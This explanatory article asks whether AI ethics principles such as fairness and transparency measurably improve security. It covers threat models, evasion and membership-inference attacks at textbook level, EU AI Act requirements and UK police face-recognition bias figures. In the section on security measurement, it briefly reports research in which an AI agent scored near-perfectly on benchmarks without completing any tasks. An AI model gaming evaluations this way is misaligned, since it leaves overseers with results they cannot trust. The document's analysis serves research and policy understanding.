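# Do Ethical Principles Such as Fairness and Transparency Make AI Systems Measurably More Secure?

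## What are ethical principles and security properties?

An ethical principle for AI is a general statement of how an AI system or its makers should behave, such as that the system should treat people fairly or that its makers should be open about how it works. Since about 2016, governments, companies and professional bodies have published many such principles, usually as short lists. A security property is a much narrower statement about a particular attacker, and a test can show it to be false. For example, a spam filter might have the property that a given attack succeeds in at most 1% of attempts. Whether systems that follow ethical principles also have better security properties is a question of fact.

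### Where the principles came from

The usual reference for what the lists contain is Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), a review of 84 documents with principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18; most of the rest came from universities, professional societies, campaigning organisations and international bodies. The reviewers tagged passages in the documents and grouped the 1,180 tags that concerned an ethical principle under eleven headings. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). Fewer than half of the documents mentioned beneficence, or doing good (41), freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28), sustainability (14), dignity (13) or solidarity (6).

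These numbers count mentions, so a company's single web page weighs as much as a long parliamentary report, and they don't show whether anybody followed the principle. The sample also leans towards rich countries. The United States and the United Kingdom together supplied 34 documents, and no African or South American country supplied one of its own. Later research still uses the same headings, though. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) compares ten such reviews, the largest covering 200 guidelines, and the same few names recur in nearly all of them. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) surveys the ways computer scientists try to measure AI ethics and sorts them by the eleven principles of 2019.

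### What fairness and transparency mean in the lists

Fairness has several meanings. Most authors use it to mean preventing or reducing unwanted bias. Some speak of discrimination, though Jobin and colleagues found that term much less common in company documents. Others mean diversity, equal access to the benefits of AI, or a right to appeal against a decision and obtain redress, which nobody can determine from a model's outputs.

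Experimenters use a narrower definition of fairness. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of how defences against one risk to a model affect its other risks, treats a model as discriminatory when its behaviour, such as its accuracy or error rates, differs between groups such as ethnicities or genders. A fairness intervention changes the data, the training or the outputs to try to shrink those differences. Shrinking them may leave much of the wider principle unaddressed. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a system whose predictions are roughly balanced across demographic groups but which people with disabilities cannot use.

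Transparency covers two different practices, explanation and disclosure. An explanation is information that comes with a prediction and shows why the model made it. For example, a bank might tell a refused applicant that her short credit history counted most against her. Disclosure is information that a developer or operator publishes about the system as a whole, such as its training data, test results or past failures. Authors who ask for disclosure disagree widely about what should be disclosed. Jobin and colleagues found requests for source code, the system's limits, the evidence behind its use, and figures on investment in AI.

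Explanations and disclosure give information to different people. Anyone who can query the model can collect explanations repeatedly, on inputs they choose. Disclosure reaches everyone at once, including independent testers who would otherwise have had no access. The usual argument for transparency in the lists, in either sense, is that it reduces harm and improves AI. That prediction could turn out to be true of one practice and false of the other.

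### What makes a system secure

Security engineers traditionally work towards three goals. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read protected information. Integrity means that nobody without authority can tamper with the system or use it for their own purposes. Availability means that the system works when its legitimate users need it. NIST applies the same standard to AI and considers a system secure if it can maintain all three through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use.

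*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning models, groups attacks by the security goal they defeat. An attacker who gets a fraudulent payment past a fraud detector violates its integrity. One who slows the detector until no shop gets an answer in time breaks its availability. One who gets it to reveal its training records or internal parameters breaches its confidentiality, which researchers in this field tend to call privacy.

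Security properties can be tested only against a specified attacker. A bicycle lock that stops a passer-by may not stop a thief with a bolt cutter. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The capabilities that Vassilev and colleagues list include control over part of the training data, control over the inputs at the time of use, and query access, which means only sending inputs and reading the answers. The attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker knows the training data and the model's architecture, to "black-box", where the attacker knows almost nothing about the system and uses the same interface as any customer. White-box attackers are seldom realistic, but researchers assume them to test a system against the worst case.

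The scheme has held up as the technology has changed. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft successor, keeps goals, capabilities and knowledge as its dimensions. NIST (2026) announced in November that the draft's focus had moved to agentic systems, which take actions of their own instead of only returning answers.

Most experiments on fairness and transparency study one or more of four attacks. In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that the model misclassifies it. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data to change how the model behaves. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training data. In model extraction, the attacker queries the model and uses its outputs to build a copy.

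Evasion has a compact mathematical form, which Duddu and colleagues give as follows. Take an input x with the correct label y, and a model f. The loss ℓ is a number for how wrong the model's prediction is. The attacker looks for the change δ that makes the loss as large as possible while the change itself stays small:

maximise ℓ(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The bound ε is part of the threat model. It is tiny for an attacker who may only change a photograph imperceptibly and large for one who can paint a road sign. A model that withstands imperceptible changes may well fail against the paint.

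Membership inference also uses the loss. Training lowers a model's loss on the records it learns from, so the loss tends to be lower on those records than on unfamiliar ones. Vassilev and colleagues describe one of the simplest attacks, which compares a record's loss with a fixed threshold, such as the average loss on the training data, and guesses that the model was trained on the record if the loss is below the threshold.

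A security property of a model is almost always a test result. Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions, but as of March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues knew of no comparable proofs for widely used machine-learning algorithms. They add that new defences often look very strong and then quickly fail against attacks their designers had not foreseen. A figure such as "at most 1% of attempts" therefore applies only to the attacks that were tested.

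Reliability is how consistently a system performs as intended in ordinary use, with no attacker present. NIST borrows a definition from an international standard, which describes reliability as performance without failure for a given time under given conditions, but an attacker does not keep to those conditions. *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, by Tuovinen and Halunen, describes how researchers in 2018 altered road signs in ways that left them legible to human drivers but confused the software meant to read them. Such software can be highly reliable on ordinary roads and still have this weakness. The term "robustness" can be confusing because NIST uses it for steady performance across varied circumstances, hostile or not, while researchers who study attacks often mean only the ability to withstand them.

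### Counting right and wrong predictions

Much of the evidence on both fairness and security is based on counting errors in a table called a confusion matrix. In an invented example, a bank runs a fraud detector on 1,000 payments, 100 of which are fraudulent.

| | Flagged as fraud | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Legitimate payments | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |
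| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of legitimate payments that the detector flags. There are 45 + 855 = 900 legitimate payments, so the rate is 45/900, or 5%. The false negative rate, the share of frauds that the detector misses, is 20/100, or 20%.

People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of alarms that are false, which here is 45/125, or 36%. Unlike the false positive rate, that share depends on the base rate, meaning how common fraud is. If only one payment in a hundred were fraudulent, 10,000 payments would include 100 frauds and 9,900 legitimate payments. The same detector would catch 80 frauds and wrongly flag 495 legitimate payments, so 86% of its alarms would be false even though its false positive rate would still be 5%.

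A fairness question arises once the bank divides the table by group. Say that 600 of the 900 legitimate payments come from group A and 300 from group B, and that the detector wrongly flags 18 in A and 27 in B. The false positive rate is then 3% for A and 9% for B. An honest customer in B runs three times the risk of a blocked card, and the overall figure of 5% conceals it. (Which gaps of this sort a fair system has to close is a matter of choice, and the various fairness metrics embody different choices.)

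The question becomes one of security if the fraudsters learn what the detector looks for and change their payments so that 60 of the 100 get through. The false negative rate then triples from 20% to 60%, while the model and its false positive rate stay the same. A test on last year's payments would not have predicted the increase. Measuring security requires an attacker, or a tester acting as one, to choose the cases, whereas reliability figures come from a sample of ordinary cases.

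### How a principle can bear on a security property

A principle may include a security property, support it or conflict with it.

Many guidelines name security as a principle in its own right. *Never trust, always verify* (2022) catalogues several from governments. Australia's list has "privacy protection and security" as one principle and "reliability and safety" as another, and New South Wales and India also pair privacy with security. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) summarises a review of 22 guidelines by the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff, in which 73% dealt with safety and cyber-security, the same share as dealt with transparency. Tuovinen and Halunen nevertheless conclude that security usually appears as a requirement implied by some higher principle. The disagreement is partly about how to classify security. Jobin and colleagues put the word "security"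 under non-maleficence, together with "safety", "harm" and "precaution", so their count of 60 documents under that principle does not show how many mention security.

If a list of ethical principles includes security, developers who follow it must secure their systems, so citing the result as evidence that ethics makes systems secure would be circular. The open question is whether other principles, especially fairness and transparency, make systems more secure. Even an explicit security principle is usually much less specific than a security property. The Asilomar principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017, require AI systems to be "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime". Nobody could test this requirement without first specifying an attacker and a threshold.

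Fairness depends on security, because an attacker who poisons a lender's training data can bias its decisions. Tuovinen and Halunen describe security as a necessary but not sufficient prerequisite for several ethical principles, perhaps all of them. They may well be right, but it does not follow that a fairer model is harder to attack. On transparency, NIST claims only that it is difficult to find out whether an opaque system is secure, and that a transparent one is not necessarily secure. On this account, transparency helps people look for weaknesses, and any gain in security depends on what they then repair.

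Transparency can also conflict with security, because attackers can inspect the system too. Tuovinen and Halunen cite research in which methods for explaining a model's decisions made systems more susceptible to attacks on their performance and on sensitive information. They hesitate to call this a trade-off and treat it more as a reminder to defend such systems with particular care. Vassilev and colleagues do report trade-offs between explainability and resistance to attack. They add that a model optimised for resistance may become less fair, and they think it may be impossible to maximise all these qualities at once. Their analysis still leaves room for the milder view, because a strict trade-off exists only between systems that are already as good as they can be on one quality for a given level of the other. Other systems can improve on both, so an experiment in which fairness rises and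 security falls may reflect a poorly tuned model rather than an unavoidable conflict.

Some conflicts are between a system's operator and the people it affects. Ethics guidelines describe security mainly as something the operator owes those people, whereas operators have traditionally protected their own assets. Tuovinen and Halunen give the example of printed spectacle frames that defeat facial recognition. To the operator of the cameras, wearing the frames is a successful evasion attack. A wearer who is not hiding a crime can answer that he never agreed to the collection of his data and is protecting his privacy.

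## How is a principle turned into a measurement or a requirement?

Nobody can measure fairness or security directly, so testers measure something narrower, such as the share of loan applications that a model approves, and use the result as evidence about the principle. Lawmakers must likewise write duties that an inspector can check. Rismani and colleagues describe the steps between a principle and the harm it should prevent, borrowing from engineers who study accidents in complex systems.

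### From principle to harm

Suppose the principle is fairness and the system decides on loans. The tester first chooses an attribute, which is an observable property of the system or one of its parts. Here it could be how approvals are spread across groups of applicants. A measure assigns a number to the attribute, and a criterion is the threshold that the number must meet. If the number doesn't meet the threshold, the system is in a hazardous state, in which people could be harmed, for example by being refused a loan that a similar applicant from another group would have received.

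In a hypothetical example, a model approves 300 of 500 loan applicants from group A (60%) and 135 of 300 from group B (45%). A common measure of fairness divides the lower rate by the higher, which gives 0.75. Practitioners often apply a rule of thumb that the ratio should be at least 0.80, so this model fails. Nine more approvals in group B would raise its rate to 48% and the ratio to exactly 0.80, which is enough to pass. The ratio does not depend on which nine applicants are approved, so they could include people who cannot repay.

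The same steps can produce a security requirement. For a fraud detector, the attribute might be how easily a criminal can get a fraudulent payment through, the measure might be the success rate of a particular attack, and the criterion might be a maximum success rate of 1%. The hazard is then a detector that lets more of these attacks through, and the harm is stolen money. The tester also needs a threat model, which the loan example didn't need. A lender can't use its result on the 80% rule to estimate how often an attack on its model would succeed.

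### What researchers measure

To find the measures computer scientists have proposed, Rismani and colleagues searched two large computing libraries for papers published between January 2017 and August 2023, and added more from citations and experts' suggestions. They screened 1,618 papers and kept the 257 that proposed a way to measure whether an AI system follows one of Jobin and colleagues' eleven principles. These papers contained 791 measures. For each measure, the reviewers recorded the principle, the part of the system being assessed, any criterion, and the related hazard and harm. Two reviewers coded the first 100 measures independently and then agreed on an approach. The lead reviewer coded most of the rest, so the finer categories depend a good deal on one person's judgement.

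Fairness accounts for 367 of the measures (46.4%) and transparency for 167 (21.1%). Privacy has 112 and trust 84. The other seven principles share about 80. They include non-maleficence, the category in which Jobin and colleagues placed security. Some of the privacy measures are effectively security measures, such as one that estimates how often an attacker correctly infers a sensitive fact about someone. Otherwise, security barely appears. This is partly because the search looked for papers presented as measuring ethical principles. Researchers who test attacks on models seldom describe their work that way, so the counts are better evidence that ethics and security researchers work separately than that security tests are scarce.

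Most of the measures assess a single component. Overall, 57.3% assess the model, 42.6% its output, 25.4% how users interact with the output, and 16.2% the data (some cover more than one part). Among fairness measures, 87.5% assess the model or the output. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced. Apart from some work on energy use and emissions, the papers also did not discuss how to repeat a measurement over time. That omission would matter even more for security, since attackers change their methods after a system is tested.

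Only 213 of the measures, or 26.9%, came with an explicit criterion, and few of those papers discussed where the threshold should lie. Most of the criteria concern fairness and require equal treatment of groups or individuals in some respect. For transparency, typical criteria are that a good explanation should be sparse or stable, which leaves practitioners to decide how sparse or stable. The reviewers accept that thresholds vary with the setting and that some measures can do without one. But showing that following a principle improves security requires a test that the system could fail, and a measure without a threshold doesn't provide one.

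The review is also dated, since it stopped collecting papers in February 2024 and dealt with systems built for a single application. General-purpose models have broader and less predictable uses, and Rismani and colleagues expect them to be harder to assess.

### Whether the number captures the principle

A measure has construct validity to the degree that it captures the quality it is named after. Height in centimetres is a precise measurement but a rough guide to a person's size, because two people of the same height can differ greatly in weight. The approval ratio in the loan example is just as precise, but it is a doubtful measure of fairness because nine arbitrary approvals can turn a fail into a pass. Rismani and colleagues cite Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, who argued in 2021 that common fairness metrics often conflate fairness itself with one way of calculating it.

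Different measures of transparency can give conflicting results. One kind tests whether an explanation is faithful to the model. The tester hides the features that the explanation marked as important and records how far the model's performance drops. Another kind asks users whether they feel they understand the system. A simple, persuasive and wrong explanation could score badly on the first and well on the second. A company that reports only the second could call its system transparent even though its users misunderstand it.

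Security scores have the same weakness. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the field had not yet settled what it means to measure whether an AI system is secure. Gary McGraw, a cofounder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, which studies AI security, told the magazine that existing benchmarks tend to test how good an AI system is at security work. A model that excels at finding software vulnerabilities may still leak its training data.

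McGraw's Berryville Institute of Machine Learning went further in May with *No Security Meter for AI* (2026). The report cites research at the University of California, Berkeley, showing that an AI agent could get near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks without completing any of the tasks. In *On AI Security*, Bruce Schneier (2026) called the report good and reprinted its summary, which holds that security is a property of a whole system and that no benchmark can measure it. The summary recommends judging how developers work. Software engineers, according to the summary, began by attacking finished products, moved on to reviewing code and design, and now mostly compare organisations' development practices.

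The advice is sensible, but good practice is only a proxy for security, and someone has to show that organisations with better practices suffer fewer successful attacks. Tests are still useful, because a single successful attack within the threat model can disprove a claim of security.

### Averages and worst cases

Even with perfect construct validity, a fairness score and a security score would be different kinds of number. Let the loss ℓ be 1 when the model f gives a wrong answer and 0 when it gives a right one, so that the average loss is the error rate. One common fairness gap is the difference between the error rates of two groups:

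| E[ℓ(f(x), y) given group A] − E[ℓ(f(x), y) given group B] |

E stands for the average over the people whom the system meets in ordinary use. The usual measure of security against evasion puts the attacker's choice inside the average:

E[ max ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ], where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The adversarial error is the average error over the inputs when the attacker makes the most damaging change possible to each one.

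A hypothetical classifier labeled 1,000 people from each of two groups and got 50 wrong in each. Both error rates are 5%, so the fairness gap is zero. The classifier computes a score, w·x + b, from the input x and answers yes if the score is above zero. An attacker who changes x by at most ε can move the score by at most ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector w. The largest shift comes from changing x in the direction of w or directly against it.

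Suppose ‖w‖ is 10 and every score lies between −2 and 2. With ε = 0.25, the attacker can move any score by 2.5, which is enough to flip every answer. He flips the 950 correct answers in each group and leaves the 50 wrong ones alone. With ε = 0.05, he can move a score by only 0.5, so he can flip only answers whose scores are within 0.5 of zero. Suppose 100 of the correct answers in group A and 300 in group B have scores that close.

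| | Error in group A | Error in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 5% | 5% | 0 points |
| Attacker with ε = 0.05 | 15% | 35% | 20 points |
| Attacker with ε = 0.25 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

This classifier is perfectly fair by the ordinary measure but useless against the stronger attacker. Members of group B are much more vulnerable to the weaker attacker, even though the two groups looked identical before the attack. The adversarial error depends heavily on how far the scores lie from zero, which has no effect on the fairness gap.

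A model can also be unfair but immune to evasion. If it refuses everybody, no attacker can change its answer by altering the input. Its error rate in each group is the share of people it should have accepted. If that share is 10% in one group and 40% in the other, the fairness gap is 30 points. So neither fairness nor resistance to evasion logically implies the other, and only experiments can show whether they tend to go together in the models people build.

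Testers also have to estimate the two numbers differently. With 1,000 people in each group and error rates around 5%, chance makes the measured fairness gap uncertain by about two percentage points either way, and a larger sample reduces that uncertainty. A larger sample is not enough for adversarial error, because the tester must also find the worst change to each input. The formula above gives that change exactly for a simple linear score, but for a large neural network the tester usually has to search for it. If the search flips 30% of the answers, the adversarial error on the tested inputs is at least 30%.

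Reliability resembles fairness in this respect. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine, so that new images look different from those the model learned from. The model may well do worse, but a tester can count its errors on a sample of the new images.

### What the EU requires

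The European Union's AI Act turns some ethical principles into law for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness. Nolte and colleagues trace the Act's security rules to ethics guidelines published in 2019 by an expert group that the European Commission appointed. The guidelines put resilience to attack under a principle of "technical robustness and safety". The Commission's first draft of the law, in 2021, moved it to a separate cybersecurity requirement.

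The official text in the European Commission's *Article 15* treats faults and attacks separately. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and also resilient to outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. Because it names types of attack, the law is closer to a threat model than most lists of principles are, but it does not specify what the attacker knows or can do, or how often an attack may succeed. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The same article requires the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but that sentence does not mention cybersecurity.

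The European Commission's *Article 13* will require the instructions for a high-risk system to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect. "When appropriate", the instructions must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people. A buyer could therefore receive both a fairness figure and a security figure, but the article sets no minimum for either.

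Nolte and colleagues identify several obstacles to applying Article 15. The Act requires systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle but does not define "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance. It also regulates whole systems, while machine-learning researchers mostly test models, and a system can be more or less secure than the model inside it. A filter on incoming data may stop an attack that would have fooled the model alone, and a badly protected database may expose people's records however well the model resists attack.

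No provider has to meet Article 13 or Article 15 yet, so nobody can yet say whether they make systems more secure. An amendment to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and credit. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* also records. Separate duties in Article 50, the subject of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, have applied since 2 August 2026.

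Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. If a provider follows a "harmonised" standard, one that the EU has formally accepted, the law presumes that its system meets the matching requirement. Any numerical thresholds are therefore likely to appear in the standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had produced one harmonised standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as setting requirements for an organisation's quality management system. The standard covers how a provider runs its operations, so a provider could meet it without its model having withstood any particular attack.

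The German standards institute DIN lists a June 2026 draft of a cybersecurity standard with "objective criteria" for deciding whether a given solution adequately deals with a given vulnerability. If the final version contains such criteria, it could supply what Article 15 lacks. Without them, checking compliance can mean only checking paperwork. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, breaks the legal article into actions for showing compliance. Its yes-or-no items include whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests, and a provider can truthfully answer yes even if the system did badly.

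### Voluntary frameworks

Outside the EU, the best-known frameworks are voluntary. Organisations that follow NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework evaluate and document their systems' security and, as a separate item, their fairness, but each decides how much risk to tolerate. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets them. The certificate covers the organisation's management, so two certified companies could sell models that differ greatly in how easily an attacker can fool them.

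The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is narrower and more specific. Its thirteen principles are all about security, and it uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It requires developers and operators to design systems to withstand attacks and to analyse the threats to them, and recommends that the analysis cover AI-specific attacks such as poisoning and membership inference. It also requires developers to test every model and system before release, and recommends that they use independent security testers, but its provisions on design and testing set no pass mark. The code warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls their operators apply.

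Some of the code's provisions show how transparency could contribute to security. Developers who train on public data must document where it came from, and the code recommends recording each page's address and the time of collection. If someone later reports that an attacker had poisoned a certain website, the developer can check whether its pages are in the training set. Developers must also publish cryptographic hashes, short strings calculated from a file, for any model components they share. A recipient can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one to detect tampering. In both cases, specific information goes to someone who can use it against an identifiable attack. Developers would not find these instructions in a general principle of openness.

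### Tools and audits

Many software tools, checklists and training courses are meant to help people apply official frameworks to working systems. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, studied the catalogue of such tools kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries. On 17 July 2025 it held 938 tools, of which 24 were trust or quality marks, which label a system or company as trustworthy if it meets certain conditions. Transparency was the most common objective, followed by fairness and robustness. Tools for digital security, such as defences against attacks on models, were comparatively scarce, whether they were technical tools, procedures or training.

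Papademas and colleagues suggest that security tools may be scarce in the catalogue because security had lower priority, or because defences depend too much on the individual system to be packaged as a general tool. The count may also be too low. They used the OECD's labels without rechecking them, and some tools filed under robustness may also deal with attacks. A company that sells security software also has little reason to enter it in a catalogue of trustworthy AI. The scarcity therefore doesn't prove that developers lack security tools, but a developer who starts from a list of ethical principles and looks in this catalogue for help will find far more on transparency and fairness than on attackers. The trust marks mostly cover testing finished systems and monitoring them in operation. They give much less coverage to design and data collection, the stage at which a developer could still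 keep poisoned data out.

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) tries to quantify what such frameworks leave out. Five researchers read three documents line by line: NIST's framework, a data-protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, a self-assessment list based on the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. They logged a concern wherever a recommendation, if followed as written, could weaken security. They found 136 concerns, with 78 in NIST's framework, 30 in the ICO toolkit and 28 in ALTAI.

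The team scored each concern by multiplying its probability, from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (frequent), by its severity, from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic). The average scores for the three documents fell between 9.2 and 10.5 out of a possible 20. Four industry experts then reviewed a subset weighted towards the most serious concerns, and the team kept a concern if at least three of them accepted it. The researchers largely agreed on what counted as a concern. However, agreement among readers of a document does not show how well a system would withstand attacks, and nobody attacked a system built according to any of the three documents.

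The study reports a "compliance-security gap" of 69% for NIST, 75% for ALTAI and 80% for the ICO toolkit, which it presents as the share of high-risk concerns that each document leaves unaddressed. But its formula divides the number of concerns rated high or extremely high by the total number found, so the gap measures how serious the researchers judged their own findings to be. The percentages also don't match the published counts. For NIST, 49 of 78 concerns were rated high or extremely high, which is 63%, and the discussion section gives a third figure, 56%. The same calculation gives 61% for ALTAI and 63% for the ICO toolkit, so the frameworks differ by about two percentage points instead of 11.

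Some of the concerns involve no attacker. To illustrate the risks of ALTAI's undefined processes, the study cites the algorithm that predicted British students' exam grades in 2020, which caused an outcry because people thought the grades unfair. The study also acknowledges that the ICO toolkit and ALTAI were never meant as security standards, and it objects mainly to organisations that rely on them as if they were. Its most useful finding, which doesn't depend on any index, is that 32 of the 78 concerns about NIST's framework were about missing instructions and another 20 were about vague terms, such as "acceptable limits" that are never specified.

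## When is unequal performance itself a security weakness?

The classifier in the last section showed that a fairness gap and an adversarial error can change independently. But the strongest case for a direct link between fairness and security comes from systems that identify people, where the errors a fairness test counts are often security failures too. If a face lock opens to strangers more easily when its owner belongs to a particular group, owners in that group have a weaker lock.

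### Impostors and wrong suspects

Face recognition software gives a pair of face images a similarity score and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold, which the operator usually chooses. In verification, which phones and passport gates use, the software compares a face with one stored image to check that the person is who they claim to be. A false match admits an impostor. In identification, it searches a database to find out who the person is, and a false match can give the police a wrong suspect. A missed match can lock out a genuine user or leave an offender unidentified. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but more missed ones.

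In a hypothetical example, a bank lets customers log in with their faces. Group A makes up 95% of the customers, and the system mistakes a stranger for one of them once in 10,000 attempts. For the 5% in group B, this happens once in 100 attempts. Averaged over all customers, the false match rate is 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 1%, or about 0.06%, so the bank meets a limit of 0.1%. A thief who targets only group B accounts succeeds 1% of the time, ten times the limit.

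Let p be each group's share of the customers and m its false match rate. The bank reported its overall security as the weighted average, Σ p·m, but an attacker who can choose the target can pick someone from the group with the largest m. The fairness test measures each group separately, so it reveals a weakness that the average hid.

The thief in this example shows his own face. Using a mask or photograph of the customer is a different kind of attack, and a low false match rate is little indication of how well the software would resist it.

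A hundredfold gap is realistic. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, reports that false positive rates in NIST tests differed between groups by factors of ten or a hundred. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports a larger gap, citing research covered by the Federation of American Scientists. In March 2025, the top-ranked system wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. That figure compares two groups very far apart, and the ratio alone doesn't show how often errors occur in either group. If the lower rate were one in a million, the higher would be about one in 2,800, which might be tolerable for unlocking a phone but not for searching millions of faces.

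Newer software still has this problem. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that NIST's September 2026 verification results had new leaders on several benchmarks but still showed differences between demographic groups.

### The Police National Database

The best-documented case of unequal identification comes from Britain's Police National Database. It holds about 19 million custody images, and police forces run around 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). An officer submits a "probe" image, such as a still from a security camera, and software made by Cognitec returns the most similar faces. A trained operator and then an investigating officer are supposed to check any match, which counts as intelligence rather than evidence.

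The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the software for the Home Office. The laboratory used photographs of 401 people, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photographs, divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. When the person was in the database and no threshold was set, the software ranked the right image first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, which left almost no room for groups to differ.

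The groups did differ in another 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, where any match was wrong. The laboratory calculated the false positive identification rate, the share of these searches that returned at least one face scoring above the threshold. The table shows these rates as the number of searches with a false lead that police could expect per 10,000 searches for people not in the database. Its last column gives the share of searches that found the right person when that person was in the database.

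| Threshold | White | Asian | Black | Black women only | Right person found (everyone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 120 | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 400 | 550 | 990 | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 240 | 1,860 | 2,370 | 3,850 | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 1,160 | 4,370 | 5,100 | 7,160 | 99.8% |

At 0.80, the rates behind these numbers were 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The overall rate for Black people combines very different rates for women (9.9%) and men (0.4%). People aged 21 to 29 had a rate of 5.2%, compared with 0.1% for those over 41.

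Some of these figures are much more certain than others. The standard error for Black women is 2.6 percentage points, which puts their true rate between about 5% and 15%. The standard error for white people is as large as the rate itself, so the exact ratio between the white and Black rates means little. The difference between those rates is not in doubt, since chance alone would produce one this large less than once in a thousand tests.

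The real database would probably also produce more false leads overall and a smaller relative gap between groups. It is about a hundred times larger than the test database, and every extra image is another chance of a false match. Its mix of people is different too. In the arrest figures the laboratory used for comparison, white men account for 69% of arrests among the six groups and Black women for 1%. Most false candidates come from the same group as the person in the probe image, so a database that resembled those arrests would add many more potential lookalikes for white men than for Black women.

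A false match directly puts at risk someone already in the database who happens to look like the unknown person in the probe image. The people harmed by these searches are therefore people the police have previously detained, whether or not they did anything wrong.

### The threshold that police raised and lowered

Police chiefs learned of the bias in their facial recognition technology in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey describe the response in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, drawing on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the council reversed the decision the following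 month.

The Home Office and the council would not tell the journalists which threshold was in use. But according to the Home Office's summary, when a person was in the database, the software found them in over 99% of searches at the police's operational setting. Judging by the laboratory's figures, the threshold was probably about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't establish whether the higher threshold made policing worse. It means that 4,200 fewer searches in every 10,000 returned a potential match, but a potential match can be the wrong person. On the laboratory's images, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 eliminated every false match and lost only about seven correct matches in 100. If the same were true of police images, most of the missing leads would have been false. But police images are often much worse, and blur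 can lower the score of a true match too, so the forces may have lost many useful leads. Finding out would require following up the matches and counting how many were right.

Even at the higher threshold, the software's accuracy would still have differed by race. At 0.90, it found 97.9% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91.3% of the white people and 86.9% of the Black people, including 83.0% of Black men. The stricter setting removes the false matches but misses a larger share of Black offenders than white ones, so an operator who looked only at false positives would wrongly conclude that the bias had disappeared.

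The public learned of the test results in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. It called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) reported that elected police and crime commissioners said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design".

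### Replacing the software

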